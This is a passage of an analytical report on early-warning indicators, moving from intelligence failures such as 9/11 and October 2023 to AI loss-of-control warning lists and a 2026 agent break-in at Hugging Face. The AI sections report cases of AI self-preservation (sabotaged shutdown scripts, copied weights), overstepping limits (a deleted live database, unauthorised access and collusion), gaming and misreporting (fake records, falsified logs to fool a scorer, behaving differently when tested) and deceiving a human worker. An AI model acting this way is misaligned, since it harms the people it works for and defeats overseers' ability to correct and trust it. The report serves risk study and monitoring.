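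The military published its main inquiries in early 2025, and that November it released a review of them by a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman. The panel examined 25 inquiries, Lappin notes in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. It named six main causes, including neglect of the Jericho Wall plan. According to Israel National News, the panel also found that units had collected high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if professionals had analysed it properly, and concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence.

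Another retired general, Roni Numa, has been investigating how the military handled the plan. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, published in July 2026, quotes him as saying, "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas." He was also shocked that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the local culture. *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's account of an Israeli broadcast, reports preliminary findings from Numa's team, which was still working at the time. The team found that information about such a plan had been arriving since 2016 and 2017, and that the military issued guidance for studying the threat in 2018 but did no significant operational work afterward.

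The evidence is therefore strong that Israelis saw the signs but interpreted them as an aspiration, an exercise or a small raid. Weak intelligence collection also contributed. The General Staff considered Gaza's estimated 15,000 rockets the main threat from the territory, and most intelligence resources went to them. Hanauer and Connell, who wrote before the 2025 inquiries, also criticise Israeli intelligence for focusing on tactics Hamas had already used. They put more of the blame on political leaders, whom the military inquiries did not investigate.

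### Lists for a whole class of attack

One remedy is to write indicators that apply to many methods. *Forecasting Terrorism* (2004), by the American analyst Sundri Khalsa, proposes 68 indicators of terrorism in general. Most terrorist groups need money, recruits, training and a way to reach the target, whatever weapon they choose. The CIA guide recommends that teams playing the enemy help to write and update such lists. It suggests watching for signs that a group is studying targets, making bombs, deploying people and moving them to the target. Even a general list can contain assumptions from earlier attacks, such as the assumption that attackers will make bombs, which the hijackers of 2001 did not do.

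The events before 11 September show that such lists can catch general signs of a plot even when officials have no idea of the method. In late 1999 the National Security Agency analysed communications linked to men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials knew little about them but correctly suspected that two of them might belong to "an operational cadre". Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi travelled to Kuala Lumpur, then Bangkok, and reached Los Angeles on 15 January 2000. Nobody had told the FBI or the immigration service to look for them, and both later took part in the hijackings. Officials lost track of the men because of poor coordination, which a longer list would not have fixed.

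This is one favourable case, and the 9/11 Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would by itself have prevented the attacks. A general list also produces many suspects. If 1,000 groups show its signs in a year and two are planning attacks, each group has a 0.2 per cent chance of planning one. A more specific sign, 50 times as likely to come from a group planning an attack as from one that is not, would raise that to about 9 per cent. General lists are therefore better for choosing whom to investigate than for deciding when to sound an alarm. As with the military lists, there appears to be no published controlled test of how much they help.

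### Starting from one's own vulnerabilities

Defenders can also start by looking at what an enemy might attack. The CIA guide calls this a vulnerability assessment, or "defensive casing". A varied group of experts lists possible targets and ranks them by importance and weakness, then ranks them again as an attacker might. Analysts can do this without knowing the enemy's past methods, and the results can improve defences even if nobody detects a plot.

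There is good evidence that exercises and intelligence estimates can identify real dangers. The 1932 exercise exposed the danger to Pearl Harbor nine years before the Japanese attack. Clarke's exercise showed that military aircraft could not act against a hijacked plane without orders from the president, and that no procedure existed for getting those orders. An American intelligence estimate of July 1995 named the White House, the Capitol, symbols of capitalism such as Wall Street, and civil aviation among the targets most vulnerable to terrorists.

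None of this prevented the attacks. The commanders of 1941 did not act on the exercise, and Clarke's exercise ended without a clear solution. The 1995 estimate also named power grids and sports arenas, and no government can protect everything on such a list equally. The 9/11 Commission identified some seemingly affordable measures that a serious study of suicide hijacking might have suggested, such as stronger cockpit doors and instructions preparing crews for a different kind of hijacking. These would have helped even if nobody had noticed the flight students.

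The known successes are also a biased sample, because historians remember exercises that matched an attack and have little reason to study those that exposed weaknesses no enemy ever used. If Japanese planners did learn from the 1932 exercise, it also helped the attacker.

### Watching for anomalies without a list

An analyst can also look for things that don't fit. The CIA guide advises analysts to examine odd events and data, because the first clues to a sudden change are often isolated and irregular. Grabo's chronology similarly recorded events that no list had anticipated.

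The guide's best example is John McCone, the CIA's director in 1962. American intelligence had confirmed that the Soviet Union was building anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba. Most analysts thought Moscow would not risk placing nuclear missiles there. McCone reasoned that the sites made more sense as protection for hidden nuclear missiles than as a defence against invasion, and he was right. He succeeded because, after noticing the anomaly, he proposed a specific explanation and asked whether it fitted the evidence better.

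The Israeli officials who explained away the signs in October 2023 had noticed anomalies too. They had no other explanation to test, so they could easily match each anomaly with something harmless from the past. Analysts also need a baseline to recognize anomalies, and a large intelligence service will find unusual events every day. McCone's hunch was right, but one case can't show how often similar hunches by senior officials have been wrong.

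### The CIA's guide to strategic surprise

The guide's techniques come from one senior analyst's study of more than two dozen surprises between 1939 and 2010, which befell American, British, French, Israeli and Soviet intelligence. It divides surprises into three types:

- **sudden hostile action**, such as an invasion or coup, which someone plans
- **system shock**, such as the fall of a government or a financial crisis, which nobody controls
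- **tectonic transformation**, such as an industrial revolution, which builds up over years or decades.

Indicator lists are best suited to sudden hostile action, because a planner has to take steps that others may see. For a system shock, the guide recommends looking for weaknesses and possible triggers instead. Some deliberate attacks may be hard to recognise even after they have begun. For example, a biological attack could at first look like a natural epidemic.

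Its advice is sensible, but a study of surprises alone cannot show how many false alarms that advice would raise, or whether people who follow it do better than those who don't. The guide presents the techniques as a supplement to expertise. The experiment described earlier gives some reason for caution, because analysts trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses were slightly less accurate overall.

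In the weeks before the October 2023 attack, Israel's Southern Command tried one of the recommended techniques. It set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions, including the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. The teams reported at the end of September and largely agreed with the prevailing view, according to Ynet. They were also examining the mass protests along the border fence, which later proved to be cover for planting explosives.

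The red teams had only weeks, and their next conclusions were due in November. They may also have relied on the same reports and assumptions as the officers they were supposed to challenge. Still, this is one of the few cases with a known outcome in which analysts had used a recommended remedy beforehand, and the remedy did not work. A better design would have had one team use Sergeant V's interpretation to make the strongest case that Hamas was about to carry out the plan, while another team argued that it was not. Commanders could then have compared how well each case explained the exercises, the protests and the changes in Hamas's artillery.

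## Lists of warning signs for AI

People who write warning signs for advanced artificial intelligence have no past example of the disaster they fear, whereas compilers of war indicators could study earlier invasions. Their main worry is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse an AI system's unwanted behaviour. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) admit in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that there is no hard evidence yet that AI has the potential to cause this. Compilers of AI warning signs have therefore relied on logic, interviews with experts and, more recently, experiments on AI models.

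### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a noted sceptic of the dangers of AI, asked in *MIT Technology Review* what would alert people that superintelligence was near. He called his answers "canaries", after the birds that miners once used to detect bad air. He named four things that AI could not yet do:

- formulate its own learning problems, as a person learning to drive decides what to practise
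- drive a car as well as a human
- do the whole job of a doctor, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues
- hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Etzioni left out victories at Go and other games because human engineers had done most of the work by framing the problem. He also left out the full Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell it from a human, because a machine that passed would already have reached human level. He chose the signs on his own judgement and called them illustrative. If one of them appeared, he thought, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

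*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a forum post that reproduces his article, doubted that there would be ample time to prepare. It argued that an AI able to do everything a doctor does would already be close to human level, and that preparing for human-level AI might take many years. It compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund pandemic preparation until a local epidemic had begun to spread. Another forum post, *new article from oren etzioni*, argued that people would have to solve limited versions of AI safety before driverless cars and AI doctors could enter everyday use. On that view, safety work would have to start before those warning signs appeared.

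Etzioni's warning sign for conversation has now appeared. He had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. Chatbots now handle such questions easily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes leading AI systems as competent in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

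The other three are harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but Etzioni's test was human-level driving, including in unusual situations. Medical competence is only part of a doctor's job. On formulating problems, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas still falls short of deciding what to learn. Etzioni did not say who should declare a canary dead, so people can disagree about all three indefinitely.

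### Mapping milestones with experts

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for choosing canaries that did not depend on one person's judgement. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts what current AI cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
2. Bring experts together to draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second.
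3. Choose as canaries the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that stands in the way of something important.

They advised asking each expert only about what that expert knew from daily work. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods he uses, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack.

As an illustration, they drew a map based on earlier interviews with 25 experts about what was keeping AI from the level of an average adult on economically relevant tasks. They did this without the group discussion the method calls for, and described the map as far from definitive. It produced three candidate warning signs. The first was the ability to represent concepts separately, so that a system can recombine them. The second was flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning from new information. The third was "positing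 unobservables", or reasoning about things that cannot be seen in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

These signs are hard to detect because they concern how a system works inside. Cremer and Whittlestone expected the first sign to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning, and current models are good at both. Either the sign appeared without anyone noticing or the models acquired these abilities in another way. Researchers cannot easily check which, because neural networks store many overlapping features in the same neurons.

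The ambiguity also affects how much reassurance we can take from a living canary, an ability that AI has not yet gained. An arrow on the map may mean only that one ability helps with another. The absence of the first ability is reassuring only if the second requires it, which is the standard Patton set for indicators of war.

Cremer and Whittlestone's other example was voter manipulation. They assumed, for illustration, that manipulators were held back by their bots' poor command of language, because people stopped chatting once they noticed a bot. That obstacle has largely disappeared. In tests before OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, the model hired a human worker online to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle, according to Tkeshelashvili and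 colleagues.

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted governments and researchers to monitor the canaries, and citizens to debate the technology before it arrived. They preferred to include too many canaries rather than too few, because missing a real one could be much worse than wasting some resources on a false one. But they recognised that some milestones might lead to others too quickly to leave time for debate. A good map of milestones might also speed up AI research by showing researchers what to work on next.

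### Seven indicators of loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They took their approach directly from intelligence work and cite Patton's article on war indicators. Between April and October 2025 the institute held four closed meetings with people from AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy groups. It also interviewed researchers and ran two crisis simulations. The report's seven indicators come from this work and from trends in the industry.

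| Indicator | Meaning | Observable signs they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning, and invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak supervision | None specified |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs in people | Different answers in tests and in real use |
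| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Return to old behaviour after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, permissions, data or human help beyond what people have allowed | Odd network connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Failure in new settings, or obeying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose |
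| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe or truthful after release | Unlogged changes to the model |

An engineer can look for an odd network connection, much as a Cold War intelligence collector could look for a missing fire engine. Scheming is more like the broad heading "mobilisation", which someone must break down into observable acts. Inconsistent reasoning is a weak sign of scheming, because a model may also reason badly by mistake.

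The indicators also aren't steps in a sequence, in the way that a call-up of reservists is a step towards invasion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but they don't say which behaviour would come first or how long the rest would take. Some of the seven may be parts of a loss of control rather than preparations for one.

A US Senate bill from September 2025 defines loss of control broadly enough to include an AI system behaving contrary to human instruction. Read literally, this definition would count many ordinary errors as loss of control. Loss of control would then already have happened, and indicators could not give early warning of it.

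### Indicators and observed cases

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues keep the distinction between indicators and indications, but they count an observation as an indication only if it is documented, in a laboratory or in real use, and confirms an indicator. This definition is narrower than Grabo's, and their scheme would leave out an odd event that fitted none of the seven indicators.

They describe eleven kinds of indication, including these:

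- **A deleted database.** In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database although its instructions were to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.
- **A disabled shutdown.** Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not end it for every model.
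- **Selective manipulation.** In a training experiment, language models learned to identify and manipulate vulnerable users even if these were only 2 per cent of the total, while behaving properly with the rest.
- **The wrong goal.** A program trained on a game in which the coin was always at the far right learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and went right anyway.

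Some of the cases are stronger evidence than others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count security flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, citing a study that found them in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 files. They give no figure for human programmers to compare this with. They also note that models learn from public code that already contains such flaws, which is a simpler explanation than a misunderstood goal. As evidence that models hide their reasoning, they cite a paper that found, according to its title, that models "struggle to evade monitors" when a task requires written reasoning, which is partly reassuring.

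The summary claims evidence for all seven indicators, but none of the eleven entries is labelled as unauthorised resource acquisition. Two of the episodes would fit that label. In one, GPT-4 recruited a human helper. In the other, several models in controlled tests copied to another server what they identified as their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

Cases from 2025 and earlier are also a limited test of a list compiled in 2025, because the compilers knew of many of these behaviours when they chose the indicators. A better test would be how well the list predicts cases that nobody had seen when the compilers wrote it.

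### The warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues turn the indications into a colour-coded scale, citing Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American DEFCON system among their models.

| Level | Name and colour | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline, white | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Low, green | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium, yellow | Several research findings that point to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
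| 3 | High, orange | Several real-world incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or signs growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Severe, red | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that act outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Emergency, black | Failed control mechanisms and harm at scale, or a system that successfully pursues its own goals with cascading effects |

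They take no formal position on which level applied when they wrote. Their evidence rules out levels 0 and 1, because the database was deleted in real use. The deletion meets the criteria for level 2 as an isolated incident.

The case for a higher level depends on how an assessor reads the criteria. The report lists the database incident under deception, self-preservation and scheming, and level 3 requires only two indicators in the same system. The incident also involved concealment and measurable harm, which are among the criteria for level 4. If one criterion were enough, this incident with a single coding assistant would have raised the level to "severe". If an assessor requires all of them, the lack of widespread incidents keeps the level lower. Incidents since the report appeared in February 2026 can only have strengthened the case for a higher level.

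The number of indicators present is also a poor measure of seriousness, because the seven overlap. All three of the coding assistant's labels come largely from a single act, covering up its mistake. The Air Force list had the same problem, with a single event appearing under several headings.

The scale has no set period for counting incidents and no rule for lowering the level. The behaviours that models have shown in laboratories will stay in the record, so it is hard to see how an assessor could ever return to level 0. Incidents will also increase as AI spreads, even if each use is as safe as before. An assessor would need a rate, such as incidents per million uses, to tell greater danger from greater use.

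The scale's upper levels mostly describe damage already done. Level 5 describes controls that have already failed, whereas the Pentagon's WATCHCON reached its highest level before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. They want thresholds that prompt a stronger response, but they don't specify a response for any level and leave mitigation to later publications.

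### Developers' thresholds

The safety frameworks of companies that build the most advanced models list capabilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A model can have such a capability without ever misbehaving, because the danger may come from the person using it.

Google DeepMind's framework calls these points critical capability levels. To get warning before a model reaches one, the company uses "early warning evaluations", which are tests with an "alert threshold" set below the critical level. The gap should be large enough that a model just under the alert threshold would not reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

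Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, scores rise by 4 points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert threshold should be no higher than 68, because a model scoring 67 would reach 79 by the next test. But if progress doubled to 8 points a month, the same model would reach 91, and the company would learn of the danger too late. A lower threshold would be safer but would raise more false alarms.

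In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, which brought the framework closer to the institute's concerns.

Developers' thresholds have an advantage over most other AI lists because the company says in advance what kind of protection should follow. The company can also act before it is certain that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025 as a precaution, without having established that its new model had crossed the relevant threshold. The weakness is that one company chooses the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and pays for the response, and it can also rewrite the framework. Israel similarly relied on a single body to evaluate intelligence reports before the 1973 war.

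### Measuring how far AI does AI research

A company's tests can show that a model is able to do research without showing how much research it does. Chan and colleagues therefore propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research and development. The metrics are meant to track whether automation is speeding up AI progress, whether safety research is keeping pace, and the size of the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people exercise.

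| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; the same compared with people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of human review; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
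| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable. If a company spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, computing makes up 75 per cent of the total. If more expensive chips then raise the computing bill to $8 billion, the share rises to 80 per cent even though AI has not replaced any researchers. The metrics are more informative in combination. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be a stronger reason for concern than either change alone.

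Surveys need particular care because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools than without them but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Counts of subversion attempts can also mislead, since a company that improves its monitoring will find more attempts even if the true number stays the same.

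The sabotage experiment helps estimate how much reassurance a lack of reports should give, which the war lists left largely to guesswork. If oversight catches 90 per cent of staged sabotage and never raises a false alarm, a lack of reports has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which is strong reassurance. But models ordered to sabotage may behave differently from models that do it unprompted, so the detection rate for unprompted sabotage could be lower.

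Most of the data would come from the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, and that outsiders estimate what they can, such as the number of researchers. They do not specify what level of any metric should cause alarm.

### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND, an American research organisation, do suggest such levels. Language models did most of the drafting of their report, with human researchers directing, checking and revising it. They offer two examples of events that should make planners reconsider the assumption that very advanced AI is far away:

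- AI systems can complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks on their own.
- AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

The second depends on what people count as automation. Chan and colleagues cite a Google figure that AI already generates half of the company's new code, but writing code is only part of research. Even automating research might not speed up progress, because companies may need automation just to maintain the current pace, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

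They regard AI's contribution to AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They find that forecasters lack "continuous, real-time insight into model capabilities", and that the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to AI companies. They argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if very advanced AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend following several signs in real time, more like financial traders. Because no company wants to be the only one publishing figures that might attract regulators or help rivals, they suggest that the industry agree on common measures, perhaps with the government's help.

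### What the lists would miss

The lists differ in whether they follow what AI can do, how it behaves or how much people use it.

| List | What it follows | Who can observe it | Response attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | Capability | Anyone, through public products | Design off-switches and set limits |
| Cremer and Whittlestone | Capability | Researchers | Monitoring and public debate |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Behaviour | Developers, outside testers and users | None for each level |
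| Developers' thresholds | Mainly capability | Mostly the developer | Protections the company has chosen |
| Chan and colleagues | Use, capability, behaviour and oversight | Mostly developers | None at a set level |
| Sarma and colleagues | Capability and use | Mostly developers | Revise planning assumptions |

The distinction between a model's capability and its behaviour roughly matches the old military one between capability and intention. A model's capability can set off a warning before the model has done any harm, but it doesn't show that the model will do any. Bad behaviour is more direct evidence of a control problem, but it may appear only after a model is in use, or only in tests that provoke it.

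Tracking how a company uses AI could also help detect passive loss of control. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio distinguishes this, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, from active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss both, but all seven of their indicators describe actions by an AI system. A company could hand over one decision after another to a well-behaved model without any of the seven appearing. The metrics for decisions, researchers' time and AI permissions would be more likely to reveal this, if the company collected them and someone outside could see the results.

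## Testing AI lists against the conditions warning needs

The record of war and terrorism suggests five conditions for a useful warning list:

- The threat has to pass through preparatory steps.
- Someone outside has to be able to observe those steps.
- The steps have to be rarer in ordinary times than before the event.
- The watched party must not be able to hide or fake them easily.
- Someone who receives the warning has to be in a position to act.

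A Soviet invasion of western Europe would have met most of these conditions, while an American decision to launch nuclear missiles, which the KGB tried to detect through RYAN, would have met very few. AI falls in between, and the best evidence comes from an incident in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks, broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards.

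The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

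The main events were:

- **May:** Agents in OpenAI's research environment began using unauthorised message boards.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using such a board and decided that the evaluation could continue.
- **8 July:** Agents in a new round of tests set up another board, and more than 50 joined within hours.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
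- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had detected itself.
- **19 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings, gives the May date, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* gives the date OpenAI noticed.

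### Does the danger pass through steps?

Before this attack, agents had been communicating without permission for two months, so anyone who had listed that as a warning sign could have seen it. But such communication was not necessary for an attack, since a single capable agent might break into an outside system alone. A lack of messages would therefore have been weak evidence that no attack was coming.

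An AI system that permanently escaped its developer would still need resources such as computers to run on and a way to reach them. Unauthorised access to outside systems is therefore the closest thing on the AI lists to Patton's strict indicator. But it may come so late that it is already part of the disaster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, for example, that more capable systems might form lasting networks outside their operators' infrastructure.

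Their main subject, an "intelligence explosion", has clearer steps. In this scenario, companies would first hand over more and more AI research to AI systems, and progress would become much faster. But the later steps could follow quickly. On one set of estimates, once AI did all the research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else held it back. A company that tested its models every three months would then find about two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, between tests.

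Chan, Winter and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and a shortage of computing power could prevent such an acceleration. Still, a list that gave months of notice of an invasion might give only weeks of notice with AI.

Passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop supervising AI, may have no distinct steps. People would rely on AI a little more each month, and no single increase would look like preparation for anything.

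### Can outsiders see them?

Hugging Face saw the intruders in its own systems, but other victims apparently did not. CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, reported that AI companies' models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. None of the organisations seemed to notice, and every case came to light because a company disclosed it, according to *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* in The New Indian Express.

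Outsiders are even less likely to see the earlier signs. Only OpenAI could have seen the message boards in May, which leaves the developer to monitor itself. KGB officers had an incentive to report alarming signs whether or not they believed them, whereas an AI company has an incentive to withhold such signs, because reporting them may attract regulators or worry customers.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about the July incident and let outside investigators spend six days on its premises, but it set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also says the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

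Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that the investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the security breach. When the reports appeared, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

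METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations could take weeks or months, so they would help to revise a list but would not provide a warning in time. For a timely warning, somebody outside the company would need regular reports. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either cover companies' internal use of AI poorly or do not name the indicators to report.

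### Are they rarer in ordinary times?

War analysts could study past attacks but had few figures for quiet times. AI analysts have the opposite problem, because there has never been an AI catastrophe. They can begin to measure how common misbehaviour is in ordinary times, but not how common it would be before a catastrophe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported one such figure in August 2026. Agents in a cyber evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent), according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

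Suppose 8 per cent of runs normally include such an action. If every run that led to a disaster also included one, the sign would have a likelihood ratio of about 12. If only 8 per cent of those runs did, the ratio would be 1 and the sign would be worthless. The true ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 12, or below 1. At best, one such action would raise a risk of one in 10,000 to about one in 800.

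The rate also depends on the conditions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Everyday use might produce fewer incidents per run but many more in total. In October Anthropic described unintended actions by its Claude models, several of them during regular use, and judged their effects minimal.

Some cases are hard to count. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them. A compiler who counts that as an incident will get a higher baseline than one who does not.

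People can also take a warning sign less seriously when they have seen it often. By 27 June, agents at OpenAI had been using unauthorised message boards for weeks. That may have made the alert seem less urgent, as earlier exercises and SIM-card activations did in Israel, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

### Can a model hide or fake them?

Armies have long hidden preparations from satellites and spies. The equivalent problem for AI is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which found that models often showed this awareness in their written reasoning. The study also found that awareness reduced covert misbehaviour and that its absence increased it, so part of the improvement in the models' scores seemed to come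 from recognising the test.

Repeating a test adds almost no reassurance if most of the models it is meant to catch can recognise it, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that a test catches such a model 80 per cent of the time and always passes a well-behaved one. After one clean test, the chance that the model would misbehave falls to about 5 per cent. Now suppose that three-quarters of the models that would misbehave recognise this kind of test and behave well in it. One clean result then lowers the chance only to about 17 per cent, and ten clean results only to about 16 per cent.

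Analysts can respond by varying how realistic a test looks and comparing the results, or by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. Neither method is fully reliable, because models do not always disclose their reasoning.

In July 2026 the agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a result obtained by cheating. Many responded by looking for ways to disguise the cheating instead of giving it up. As far as METR understood, OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained falsified entries, all small-scale. The agents also altered some logs, but the investigators did not see them change the main record behind the transcripts.

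Greenblatt reports that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, because they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. That makes the behaviour less sinister, but a falsified record would mislead a human reader too. Grabo advised analysts to watch the enemy's hardware because an attacker has to use it eventually. For AI, the equivalent is evidence the model cannot alter, such as network traffic and logs stored out of its reach.

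Developers could also hide things, for example by leaving incidents out of their reports. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* observes that developers still have considerable power to define both the risks and the terms on which others examine them.

### Is anyone placed to act?

AI developers can respond faster than any government warned of war, because they can stop a test. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during its evaluation. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI's staff could have done the same on 27 June, eleven days before the tests that led to the break-in, but judged it unnecessary.

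This resembles the warnings about Kuwait and Gaza, in which officials saw signs and chose a mild interpretation. The comparison with the British institute is not quite fair, because the institute reacted to activity on the live internet, while OpenAI's staff were looking at agents in an internal environment. But the downside of stopping was probably modest in both cases, which lowers the threshold for acting, so even a small chance of a break-in might have justified it.

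CERT-In has asked developers to stop a run automatically if an agent touches an outside system. With this rule, no one would have to persuade a tired staff member to stop the run, but it would apply only after an agent had got out. A rule that also covered unauthorised communication would give earlier warning and probably more false alarms.

There is no agreement on what would justify acting on slower dangers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its measures of automated research would trigger limits. They suggest instead that independent auditors ask the researchers responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI's help, and that the work stop if the researchers can't. This gives a company a clear rule, but it tests whether people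 understand the work rather than whether the work is dangerous.

### Repeated tests and readable logs

Israeli analysts could not rerun the autumn of 1973 to check whether a safeguard against war would work. AI researchers can run the same test hundreds of times, change one condition and run it again. If 8 per cent of runs normally include an unauthorised action, and a developer adds a safeguard that has no effect, there is only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing no such action in the next 40 runs.

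People monitoring AI can also read what the agents wrote to themselves. The investigators of the July incident had about 1,300 transcripts containing agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could therefore check why agents had joined the attack, whereas Cold War analysts could rarely establish intentions so directly. But there was so much material that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

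These advantages suggest a way to partly make up for the lack of past catastrophes. Researchers could choose a lesser event that has happened many times, such as an agent entering a system without permission, and measure which signs came before it. They could then estimate both parts of the likelihood ratio for that event. They would still have to guess whether the same signs would precede a much larger loss of control, and evaluation awareness would complicate the measurements.

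### The incident on the warning scale

The Institute for Security and Technology published its warning levels five months before the July incident, so the incident is a fair test of them. The table applies the main criteria to the incident.

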